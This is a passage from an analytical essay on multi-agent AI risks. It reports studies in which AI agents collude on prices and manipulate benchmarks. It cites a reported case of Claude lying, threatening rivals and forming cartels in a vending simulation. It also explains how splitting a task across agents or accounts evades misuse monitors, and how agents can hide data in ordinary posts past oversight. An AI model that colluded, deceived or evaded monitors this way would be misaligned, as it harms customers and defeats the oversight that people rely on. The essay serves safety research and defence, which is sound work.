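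Finally, somebody has to see all the actions together. If two companies each see five of the ten actions, both calculate 3.1% and neither has much reason to investigate. Anthropic notes that it can see only how people use Claude. If GTG-1002 had divided its work among several developers' models, each developer would have seen only a fraction of the evidence. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer, no company sees any of the activity. Companies could share their records, but most of those records would be about innocent customers.

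### Isn't one agent enough?

None of this requires several agents, since one person can divide a harmful task into a series of requests to a single agent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studied this case, using harmful tasks with three to thirteen parts. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful conversations from innocent ones well, with an AUROC of 0.95 (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect).

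The monitors were much worse at timing, and all of them did poorly. A monitor's first alarm counted as timely if it came after the agent had committed to something harmful but no later than the step that completed the attack. A late alarm is of little use if the agent has already sent stolen data to the attacker, and a very early one interrupts work that still looks innocent. A language model played both the agent and its tools in these conversations, so real conversations may be harder to judge.

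Even with one agent, having the full record isn't always enough to catch an attack. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a secret side task over a series of code changes. Monitors that were just given more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that kept a running record of what looked suspicious caught it.

The sceptic is right that a single agent can divide up a task, but dividing it among several agents makes the attack much harder to catch. Brown and colleagues tested the same monitor on the same exercises, with the attack either kept within one conversation or spread over many accounts. At a modest rate of false alarms, the monitor caught essentially all the single-conversation attacks but only 20% of those spread over many accounts. The two kinds of attack also differed in design, so the spreading may not explain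 the entire gap.

The difficulty of monitoring depends on the number of separate records rather than the number of agents. Fifty agents may be easier to monitor than one person whose five accounts are logged separately, if all the agents' actions go into one log and a single overseer reads the whole log. A company that runs all its own agents can combine their logs.

The problem is harder when the agents have different owners. Their models are more likely to have different skills and restrictions, and the comparison between 3.3% and 43% suggests how much that can help an attacker. No owner is entitled to read another's logs, so if ten owners each see one of the ten actions in the example, each calculates a probability of 0.2%. Each can also truthfully report that its own agent passed every check, which makes it harder to decide who is liable.

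## How could agents use private information to manipulate markets and social media?

Agents can manipulate a market or a social network without exchanging messages, because all participants act on the same prices, posts and ratings, and any participant can change them. Manipulation is most useful when an agent has private information that others lack. This information may be about the thing on sale, such as a company's unpublished results. It may also be about the agent itself, such as that it does not intend to honour its bids or that it runs forty of the accounts in a discussion.

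Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also cite Franzmeyer et al. (2024) on the related danger that agents mislead other agents about what they observe.

### Why does a price react to someone who knows nothing?

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested AI traders in the standard model of trading on private information, which Albert Kyle published in 1985. An asset turns out to be worth v more (or less) than people expected. A few informed traders know v, while "noise traders" buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sets the price but sees only the sum of all orders, y, and can't tell who placed them. The price therefore moves away from its expected value by

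p = λy,

where λ is the price change per unit ordered.

The noise hides informed traders' orders, so the price never fully reflects what they know, and they can profit from the difference. But an order of size x moves the price by λx whoever places it, so a trader who knows nothing about the asset can also push the price up. People who treat the price as evidence of value will then overestimate what the asset is worth.

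The same model shows how informed traders would gain from colluding. In Tran and Yu's version, two competing informed traders move the price, on average, two-thirds of the way to the asset's true value. If they colluded, each would trade about a quarter less. The price would then move only halfway, and their joint profit would be one-eighth higher.

### Losing money in the market on purpose

A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as an average price or an interest rate, that contracts use to decide who owes what. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, point out that the data behind a benchmark often come from parties with an incentive to distort it. For example, a trader whose contract would pay $5 million if the benchmark rose by a cent could lose $1 million buying the asset at inflated prices to push it up, and still profit.

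Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, found that a trading agent could learn to manipulate a benchmark on its own. They trained it by trial and error in a simulated market, rewarding it for profit. When the agent manipulated the benchmark, it earned less from its trades but more than made up the difference through its gain from the benchmark. An overseer who saw only the trades would have thought the agent was trading poorly. The traders' combined profits also rose once the benchmark gains were included, so much of the cost fell on outsiders who had invested on the other side of the benchmark.

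Manipulation doesn't always require a benchmark. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) shows that manipulative strategies exist in a model of a single asset where the lasting effect of a trade on the price is not proportional to the trade's size.

Manipulators also have to avoid detection, which can make their manipulation less effective. Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, studied spoofing, in which a trader places orders it means to cancel so that others misjudge demand. One program learned to make a spoofer's orders resemble those of an ordinary market maker, while another learned to distinguish the disguised orders from real market-maker orders. The disguised orders moved the price less.

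Spoofing can be harmful, but a spoofer usually has to choose between a strong effect and a good disguise. Steganography is different because the receiver of a hidden message may have a key, and can read the message even if it looks entirely ordinary. A spoofer's victims have no key, so the orders can mislead them only by looking like news about demand, and a regulator can see the same orders.

### How can two sellers collude without talking?

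Much of economists' concern about self-taught collusion comes from an experiment by Calvano et al. (2020), in which pairs of programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method that records how well each action has worked in each situation. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. After long training, they kept prices above the competitive level and responded to a price cut with cuts of their own, which they gradually reversed.

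The arithmetic of that market explains why this works. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reuses the market with language models and gives its main figures. Each unit costs 1 to make. When both sellers charge the competitive price of 1.47, the market is in a Nash equilibrium, so neither can gain by changing its price alone. When both charge 1.92, they earn as much together as a monopolist who owned both firms. The middle row of the table follows from the same demand formula.

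| Prices | First seller's profit per round | Second seller's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| First cuts to 1.66, second stays at 1.92 | about 41 | about 20 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.29 | 22.29 |

A seller that undercuts its rival gains about 7 in that round. If the rival charges the competitive price in the next round, the first seller then loses about 11 compared with having left its price alone. One round of punishment therefore makes undercutting unprofitable, as long as the seller values the next round at least about two-thirds as much as this one. The sellers need no other way to communicate, because each can see the other's price and respond to a cut by lowering its own.

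Sceptics doubted that real firms would use such programs, because the programs take a long time to train and a competitor who understands them can easily exploit them.

### What happens when language models set the prices?

Language models don't have to learn pricing from scratch, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the models would collude without the long training. They gave each of two sellers a GPT-4 agent with instructions in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw its own recent sales and profits and both sellers' prices. The instructions didn't mention cooperation or reveal that the rival was a program.

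The researchers ran the 300-round market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level. The first included repeated reminders to protect profitability, while the second included a note that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Agents with the first set charged substantially more, and their profits came close to the monopoly level. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without intending collusion.

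In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. The average profit was 27.19, a little under halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

The agents kept written plans, some of which included concerns about price wars. To test whether these concerns affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price slightly, by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge.

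*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) found high prices in a different kind of market, where firms decide how much to produce and total output determines the price. In nine runs with two GPT-4 firms, the average price ranged from 110% to over 180% of the competitive level. The firms sometimes produced only half as much as in a competitive equilibrium.

With five firms of different sizes, the average price was 12% to 32% above the competitive level, though there were only three runs. The four largest firms held back production, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its competitive amount and profited from the high price the others maintained. When the researchers made the two largest firms choose whatever output would maximise their profit given the previous round's output, prices fell almost to the competitive level.

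Deshpande and Jacobson call this deliberate collusion. They note that GPT-4 was evidently able to find the competitive optimum, because it did so against a fixed or simple opponent. This is some evidence for their view, but a model can do well against a predictable opponent and still misjudge a changing one.

### Would anyone punish a price cut?

Sellers may charge high prices because they are colluding or because they are bad at pricing. Telling these apart requires knowing what would happen if a seller cut its price, but sellers in a stable market don't do this. Tran and Yu therefore copied running markets, forced one seller in each copy to cut its price for a round, and compared its rival's reaction with the rival's behavior in the original. They used the same random draws in both versions wherever possible, so that any difference would come from the cut.

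The test worked on programs known to punish. Q-learners in Calvano et al.'s market responded to a price cut with one about 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first lost money by doing so. But of nine language-model pricing agents given only written instructions, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions.

The other models' high prices mostly came from crude habits. Tran and Yu tested seven set-ups, using their own instructions, by expressing every amount in a currency unit worth a tenth as much. This should make no real difference, but it changed the relative price level in six of them. The agents' writing was also a poor guide to their behavior, since several models wrote about price wars that they never waged.

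These results weaken one part of Fish and colleagues' case. They found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, and suggested that this could be reward and punishment. Tran and Yu got the same pattern from an agent instructed to care only about the current round, which would have no reason to punish anyone. Ordinary competition can also produce the pattern, because matching part of a rival's price cut is often profitable. Whatever explains the pattern, Fish and colleagues did observe high prices.

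Training can lead pricing agents to enforce high prices when instructions don't. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against two kinds of rival. It learned to keep prices high against a rival that copied its last price, and to match price cuts against a rival that repeatedly undercut it. When they paired each trained model with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit, but only the pair trained against undercutting responded to a price cut. That response made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

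Customers pay the same whether or not sellers would punish a rival for cutting its price. But if no seller would, one that experiments with lower prices could lower prices across the market, and better instructions might be enough to make that happen. Sellers that expect to be punished have a good reason not to try.

### Do prohibitions or fines stop collusion?

The fullest test of remedies concerns a less overt form of collusion, in which firms divide up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two firms run by language models sold the same two products. When each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival, it tended to take most of that product's sales. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this market and compared three sets of conditions.

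In the first, the firms had no rules beyond those of the market. In the second, their instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, a monitoring program checked public data and could issue warnings, impose fines or suspend a firm. Fines began at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200. Every firm saw its status each round and could regain good standing. The monitor used fixed statistical thresholds rather than a language model, and it didn't directly alter the firms' decisions.

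The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with itself and with each of the others, making six pairs. They ran each pair 15 times under each set of conditions and scored every run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depended on how concentrated the sales of each product were and how much each firm specialised, compared with a competitive equilibrium.

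| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scored 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scored 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the written ban brought "no reliable improvement". Severe collusion fell from 50% to 44.4%, but with 90 runs in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly half the time. Results also differed between models. Under the ban, the average score of the Grok pair fell from 3.20 to 2.40, while that of the GPT-5 Mini pair rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

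Penalties lowered the score for all six pairs. The researchers attribute this to the same trade-off as in Motwani and colleagues' incentive argument. Collusion is no longer profitable once the expected penalty is at least as large as the extra profit, whether or not the firms care about the rule.

The penalties didn't deter every firm from the start. The monitor intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The firms seem to have changed their behavior largely after it intervened.

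The monitor also checked for concentration and specialisation, the same two factors that determined the score. Firms that learned to stay below its thresholds would therefore have scored better even if they had found another way to collude, a danger the researchers acknowledge.

A more basic problem is that dividing a market doesn't necessarily raise prices. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the firms in the original experiment often settled on about 80 units of a product from one firm and 5 from the other. The published demand formula sets the price at 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity, so 85 units would sell for 57.5 each. If one firm's costs are 40 per unit and the other's are 50, the competitive equilibrium is about 73 units at 63.3 each. The scoring rule would class the 80–5 split as severe collusion, even though buyers would get more of the product at a lower price.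 The penalties clearly made firms divide the market less, but the main results cover market shares and profits, not prices, so they are weak evidence that buyers benefited.

### The Vending-Bench cartels

Agents that can talk to each other may form a conventional cartel. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, a 2025 paper on simulated metals trading, language-model sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages.

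The best-known example comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson reports that Anthropic's Claude lied, threatened rivals, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels in the simulation. Anthropic blamed its training for business tasks and the training it had recently introduced to help Claude resist manipulation by hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

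If Anthropic is right, an attempt to make its agents safer made them treat others worse. A developer can't easily abandon the original aim, because an agent that gives in to every hostile message is also dangerous. The episode also shows that collusion can depend on fairly specific training choices, which is encouraging because a developer can reverse them once it notices the problem.

### Why does competition law fit tacit collusion badly?

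Competition law mainly targets agreements. If two managers agree to raise prices, that is normally illegal, and investigators can look for emails that show it. If each manager independently decides not to undercut the other because it would start a price war, there may be no offence, although customers pay just as much. A law against reacting to competitors' prices would make little sense, because firms have to react to them to compete.

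The Vending-Bench cartels would fit this law fairly easily, since the agents used messages to form them. Tacit collusion between pricing agents leaves no agreement to find, and the owners may not even know about it. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would collude, and it assured them that it wouldn't. They imagine a careful merchant asking a chatbot the same question. Several merchants could each receive the same assurance, use the same model in good faith, and end up with collusive prices.

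*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how two sellers can end up colluding because they delegate pricing to the same model. The model's built-in tendencies influence both sellers' prices, so it's hard to say who agreed with whom.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people only because they find it hard to sustain, and that this reason disappears if AI agents can easily sustain it. The paper therefore proposes requiring agents to be certified before they make market decisions. The argument is sound if agents can easily sustain tacit collusion, but Tran and Yu's results suggest that most language models don't yet sustain this kind of collusion.

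Enforcers have signalled that ignorance will not be much of an excuse. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Department of Justice, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted in Fish and colleagues). This may encourage companies to test their pricing software, but it doesn't settle what a prosecutor would have to prove if the tests found no problem and prices rose anyway.

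### Do laboratory results carry over to real markets?

None of these experiments took place in a real market. In most, two sellers with fixed costs and demand competed hundreds of times. Sceptics expect collusion to be harder with many firms or rapidly changing conditions, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) supports them. In its experiments, language-model agents raised prices by 22% when they were alike. The increase fell to 10% when one agent was less patient than the other, and to 7% when one had more data than the other. With five agents instead of two, coordination didn't develop before the experiment ended. Coordination broke down when a language model faced a Q-learner.

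Other results suggest that variety is weaker protection than this. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, mixed pairs divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model did. The auction study found that mixed groups of sellers weren't always less prone to collusion, and Deshpande and Jacobson found raised prices with five firms. Even the fragility paper warns that differences in ability alone may stabilise collusion. The protection seems to depend on how the agents differ, and on whether they still have the same goal and see the same information.

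Collusion may also become more robust as companies tune their agents. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an automatic process that repeatedly rewrote agents' instructions. The tuned agents priced more steadily and colluded better than untuned ones, including in new simulated markets with different demand. A company that tunes its pricing agent for profit could similarly make it better at colluding without intending to.

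The best evidence from outside the laboratory is still the rise in German petrol margins, which involved older pricing software. It suggests that algorithmic collusion is not just a product of artificial experiments, but it doesn't show whether language models would also collude. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing, so data from real markets may soon be available. Price data alone would not show whether agents would punish a price cut, since Tran and Yu's two trained pairs had almost identical prices. To find that out, a regulator would need access to the agents themselves, or a company willing to cut its prices as an experiment.

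### How can many accounts fake a consensus?

Agents could manipulate social media much as they could manipulate a market, with posts taking the place of prices. They could also use posts to influence a market. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes a simulated trader that learned to increase its profit by changing the mood of the posts it published for other traders to read.

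People reasonably treat widespread agreement as evidence. An operator can exploit this by making one source look like many, which creates a false consensus. For example, if a restaurant's owner posts ten recommendations from different accounts, readers who think ten strangers wrote them may conclude that the restaurant is probably good, even though the ten are worth no more than one. The operator's private information is who controls the accounts.

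A reader who treats ten posts from one source as independent reports makes the same mistake as an overseer who treats related clues as independent. Suppose the reader thinks a rumour has a 10% chance of being true, and that one independent report would double the odds. One report raises the probability to 18%, and ten independent reports would raise it to about 99%. If all ten posts come from one source, the probability should still be 18%, but the misled reader will put it at about 99%.

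People make this mistake even when they have all the information they need to avoid it. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate an unknown number from four equally reliable signals. Some participants saw the four signals directly. Others saw the first signal and three averages, each of the first signal and one of the others. They could have worked out the separate signals with simple arithmetic. Anyone who averaged the four figures gave the first signal a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. Many participants did roughly this, although others fully corrected for the repeated signal.

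On social media, readers usually don't know which posts share a source. People could once spot some campaigns by their repeated wording, but a language model can give every account its own style and history, so the posts look independent while the message stays the same.

AI agents can also be the targets of manipulation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite Affonso (2026) on markets where AI agents shop for people. Platforms and sellers in these markets can independently learn strategies that exploit the shopping agents' biases and reinforce each other, which harms customers even without an agreement between the platforms and sellers.

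### What have influence campaigns achieved?

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), a policy article in *Science*, warns that groups of AI agents could soon run influence campaigns with little human supervision. The agents would keep lasting identities, join online communities, watch how people respond and adjust their approach. They could create a false consensus and also fill the internet with text that later AI models learn from. The article is a forecast based on what the technology allows, and it doesn't measure the effect of an actual swarm.

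In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues showed Americans articles from real covert propaganda campaigns or articles that GPT-3 wrote on the same themes. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Even a model from 2020 was therefore nearly as persuasive as professional propagandists. But the researchers gave participants the articles to read, while real propagandists first have to get people's attention.

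Some recent influence campaigns seem to have struggled to get attention. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), a report by the news outlet The Record, describes both as run by people who used ChatGPT as one tool among several.

The Russian operation set up a research centre in Latin America as a front, and its local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. It used ChatGPT to forge documents that it passed off as leaks, and some of the resulting stories spread so widely that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in around a dozen outlets. It also used AI to write social media comments, which hardly anyone seemed to notice.

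The comments resemble a swarm more than any other part of these operations, and they apparently achieved the least. The forged leaks and invented journalists relied on borrowed credibility, which required an office, employees or a willing editor. These results count against the idea that easily generated text alone can sway public opinion. They are weaker evidence about the swarms that the *Science* article describes, which would spend months building their own credibility before trying to persuade anyone. OpenAI can also report only the campaigns it has noticed, and it can see what the operators wrote with ChatGPT much better than what readers came to believe.

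## What does the cybersecurity framing add, and what does it miss?

Security engineers begin with a threat model, so they ask what a capable attacker could do to a system, while developers testing an AI agent more often ask how frequently it goes wrong. Suppose an agent that pays bills approves a fraudulent one in only 1 of every 10,000 random tests. The agent looks reliable by that measure, but a fraudster who finds a bill it wrongly approves can submit that bill repeatedly.

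Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that groups of agents need this kind of thinking, and that neither cybersecurity nor AI safety provides it yet. They say cybersecurity has concentrated on rigid protocols and access controls for individual systems, while AI safety has mostly studied agents one at a time.

### Who is the attacker?

A conventional threat model describes a person or organisation with a goal and some means of access, such as a thief with an employee's password. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add five attributes for cases where the attacker is an AI agent or works through one.

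Suppose an insurer uses three agents. One reads customers' claims, another checks them against the policy, and a third makes payments. A fraudster submits a claim that contains concealed instructions, and the reading agent follows them. The five attributes would apply as follows:

- **Source of intent.** Here a person wants money. In other cases the harmful aim comes from an agent's training, or from the way several agents react to one another.
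- **Degree of autonomy.** An agent that only fills in forms can do little that the fraudster didn't foresee. One that plans its own steps may get round obstacles that the fraudster never knew about.
- **Position in the network.** The reading agent comes first in the chain, so the other two depend on what it writes.
- **Reach of influence.** The reading agent can't pay anyone, but it can influence the agent that does.
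- **Access to shared memory.** If the reading agent can write to a file that the others consult later, the instructions may keep working after the insurer has rejected the original claim.

A list of people with access to the insurer's computers would not include the fraudster, who never logs in to anything. It would also not show that the insurer's least trusted input goes to the agent that all the others rely on, which is the most useful fact for the insurer.

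### One adversary, many agents

Cryptographers commonly assume that all the compromised parties in a system collude, directed by a single adversary who knows everything they know. This is often untrue, but it is cautious, because the adversary could always order the parties to act independently. A system that withstands coordinated attackers therefore also withstands uncoordinated ones, and its designer doesn't have to guess which parties would cooperate.

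The assumption can change a risk estimate enormously, because extra reviewers add no protection if one adversary controls them all.

AI agents may come close to fitting this assumption even when nobody controls them. Anderson points out that copies of a model can go wrong together, either because a harmful idea spreads from one to the next or because something in their shared environment affects them all. A file that every agent reads could affect them all without any agent contacting another. Anderson considers such failures less dangerous than deliberate plotting but thinks AI companies underestimate them. One precaution is to monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

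Many security guarantees also limit how many parties the adversary controls. A standard result in computer science concerns Byzantine faults, in which some participants may lie or behave arbitrarily. If n participants exchange unsigned messages and f of them are compromised, the rest can be sure of reaching agreement only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

A group of ten can therefore tolerate three compromised members but not four.

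The limit is much less reassuring if compromised agents can recruit others. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that the effective attacker may be a coalition that grows during the attack. They cite Gu et al. (2024), who showed that a single doctored image could spread through up to a million agents, with the number of steps growing only logarithmically with the population. If each infected agent infected one more per round, the total would pass a million after 20 rounds. In the group of ten, one compromised agent would become four after two rounds.

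Anderson suggests that more ambitious agents are more likely to recruit others because their goals require more resources than they have. The evidence for this is mixed. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 looked for others when they got stuck, but their goal remained small.

### Ten kinds of threat

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues sort the dangers into ten categories.

| Category | What can go wrong |
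|---|---|
| Privacy and information integrity | Agents leak private data through the summaries and plans they pass on, or spread false information |
| Collusion and exfiltration | Agents coordinate secretly or smuggle data out |
| Exploitation | Agents take advantage of others' computing power, data or trust |
| Swarm attacks | Many agents overwhelm a target or piece together a secret |
| Heterogeneous attacks | An attacker combines agents with different skills and restrictions |
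| Oversight attacks | Agents evade, deceive or attack their overseer |
| Cascade attacks | A local failure or infection spreads through the system |
| Conflict and social dilemmas | Agents with partly opposed goals escalate a dispute or exhaust a shared resource |
| Physical and embodied attacks | A compromised robot misleads a whole fleet |
| Sociotechnical threats | Groups of agents manipulate people and institutions |

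Some multi-agent risks don't require malice. An agent with access to medical records might write an innocent summary for an agent without that access, and the summary might contain enough detail for the second agent to work out a patient's condition.

The physical category extends familiar problems to robots. If robots share a map, an attacker who tampers with what one of them sees can cause errors in all of them. Compromised robots could also signal to each other through their positions, movements or sounds, which monitoring network traffic would not detect.

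The categories overlap. For example, two agents that hide messages from a monitor are both colluding and attacking oversight. The list has also changed since the first version, from May 2025, which had eleven categories. The revision added physical attacks and moved stealth and emergent behaviour to a separate list of problems that affect every category.

### A hidden channel along eight dimensions

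Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe eight dimensions along which attacks vary, because an attack's category doesn't determine which defence would work against it. The table applies these dimensions to two agents that share a key and leak customer data through posts on a message board.

| Dimension | The hidden channel | Consequence for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability: does the attack leave a visible sign? | None in the messages if the scheme is perfect, and a faint statistical trace if it isn't | Reading the posts may be useless |
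| Locality: where does it occur? | Between two agents, rather than inside either one | Certifying each agent separately isn't enough |
| Cascading: does it spread to agents the attacker never dealt with? | Not by itself, because other readers lack the key | Separating the two agents would stop it |
| Multi-step composition: does it combine actions that each pass inspection? | Yes, if the data is spread over many posts | The defender has to examine posts together |
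| Time horizon: how long does it take? | One post for a yes-or-no answer, months for a large file | A limit on posts protects only the file |
| Attributability: can anyone trace the harm? | A log identifies who wrote each post, but not who hid something in it | Good records narrow the list of suspects |
| Directness: is there an attacker? | Perhaps, but the agents may also have developed the code themselves | The defender should check for tampering and review the training |
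| Reversibility: can anyone undo the harm? | A customer can change a leaked password but can't take back a leaked diagnosis | Precautions have to come before the leak |

A defender can detect and respond to a flood of traffic to a website by watching the total number of requests, and the site usually recovers when the requests stop. A hidden channel between agents may give the defender nothing to respond to, and a late response can't retrieve the data. It is therefore better to restrict what the sending agent knows.

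This is useful for planning, but a defender could rarely fill in the table during an incident. Someone who has noticed only that data is missing doesn't know whether the agents used a perfect scheme, a crude one or none at all. The dimensions also leave out how likely an attack is and how much a defence costs, so a defender can't use them alone to decide which threat to deal with first.

The dimensions overlap with the categories, although Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call the two "orthogonal". Cascading appears in both lists, and a heterogeneous attack is by definition never confined to one agent. They also say that the dimensions compound, so an attack that is hard to detect, widely distributed, slow and irreversible is much harder to defend against than one that is extreme on only one dimension. This seems plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it.

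### Why can't defenders solve these problems one at a time?

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list four difficulties that affect all ten categories.

The first is stealth. An attacker may be able to hide a backdoor so well that even someone who can inspect the whole model won't find it.

Harmful behaviour can also emerge without an attacker. In a 2019 OpenAI experiment, agents trained only to win at hide-and-seek invented ways to use ramps and boxes. The Oxford team treats these tricks as harmless examples of strategies that could become security holes in a real system.

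The other two difficulties are trade-offs. Security measures can make a system less useful, and one measure can undermine another. A complete log of agents' conversations helps an investigator but exposes the private data they contain. The public keys that agents use to prove their identities could also help them set up hidden channels. In several case studies, the Oxford team measures how much a defence reduces performance. The team also says that the conflict between security, privacy and scale remains unresolved in systems of many agents.

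### How do other frameworks sort the same dangers?

Hammond and colleagues start from cooperation instead of attack in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the report published in February 2025 that the 2023 workshop keynote had previewed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced it, defines the three main failures:

- **Miscoordination** is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, as when two robots with the same owner block each other in a corridor.
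- **Conflict** is a failure to cooperate because of differing goals, as when two companies' agents sabotage each other to win a contract.
- **Collusion** is undesirable cooperation, as when two sellers' agents keep prices high.

Security is one of seven risk factors in that report, alongside information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust, and emergent agency. In the Oxford analysis, security is instead the whole subject, collusion and conflict belong to two of the ten categories, and miscoordination has no category of its own.

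The difference lies mostly in emphasis, because Schroeder de Witt and colleagues adapted several of their case studies from Hammond's report. One is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list it under cascade attacks, although the algorithms were designed to make money, not to bring down the market.

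Practitioners need something more like a checklist. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) takes the organisation's existing list of threats to AI agents and applies it to multi-agent systems. It works alongside MAESTRO, a method from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance. The Alliance's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* argues that older methods, such as STRIDE for general security and LINDDUN for privacy, fall short for systems made up of AI agents.

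Users of MAESTRO divide a system into layers and look for threats within and between them. IriusRisk's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling*, a software vendor's guide, lists seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, security and compliance, evaluation and observability, and the wider ecosystem of agents. Impersonation of an agent is a threat in the ecosystem layer, while a supply-chain attack can cross several layers. According to *MAESTRO*, a reference document for the method, the layers complement OWASP's list of threats rather than replace it.

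The insurer's engineers could use MAESTRO to review their system component by component. Hammond's three failures would help less with this because they describe outcomes. But a component-by-component review might miss a problem that doesn't belong to any one component, such as a code that two agents develop as they work. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt identified "emergent covert coordination" as a gap in OWASP's guide. They also listed breakdowns in reasoning between agents that plan and agents that carry out the plans, and the overfitting of metrics, where a system does well on the measure but not on what the measure stands for. Neither requires an attacker, so security researchers are themselves extending the word "threat" beyond attacks.

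Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects that lists that sort attacks by type don't show a designer where to put a defence. Chu instead sorts research by the system layer it concerns and how quickly the attack takes effect, which gives a grid of 28 cells. The survey covers 116 papers, some in more than one cell, for a total of 144 placements. Only nine placements (6.3%) are in the six cells for slow attacks on multi-agent coordination, the wider ecosystem or governance, where an even spread would have put about 31.

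Chu considers these the most severe threats and concludes that researchers have neglected them. That may be right, but a cell could also be nearly empty because such attacks are rare or hard to study. Chu sorted all the papers into cells alone, and the search mostly left out conference talks and company reports, where evidence of real attacks often appears first.

These frameworks are not fully independent of each other. Sotiropoulos, who co-wrote the Oxford analysis, also lists co-leading OWASP's work on agentic security as a role in slides hosted by the US standards agency NIST (Sotiropoulos, 2026).

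### What security engineers get right

The best argument for the security framing is that it makes designers plan for failures they haven't yet seen. Average results on ordinary tests don't show how a system behaves when somebody is searching for its weakest point. The same problem arises in training, because a process that rewards exploiting a loophole will tend to produce agents that exploit it, whether or not anyone intended this.

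Security engineers also favour default-deny design, which blocks everything the designer hasn't expressly allowed. A list of forbidden actions would miss any that nobody had thought of. Default-deny also leaves fewer combinations of abilities to check, which matters because abilities that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose an agent could use any of 50 tools but needs only four. Allowing only those four reduces the number of pairs that might be dangerous from 1,225 to six, which an engineer can check in an afternoon.

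Default-deny offers only limited protection against secret collusion. Agents that work together have to exchange messages, so the designer must allow a channel in which they could hide information.

A third argument is that the field should pause large-scale deployment until it has solved the problems in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong et al., 2025). The paper compares today's agents with the early internet, whose builders put connection before security and left their successors with decades of malware and retrofitted defences. Its main concern is agents from different organisations, because no common authority can check their identities or read all their logs.

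The comparison with the early internet supports early research on these problems better than it supports a pause. The early internet was insecure but enormously useful, and waiting until it was secure would have delayed those benefits. Ko and colleagues describe plausible attacks for each problem, which is a good reason to look for defences but not enough to tell whether the harm avoided by a pause would exceed the benefits lost.

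### What if nobody is attacking?

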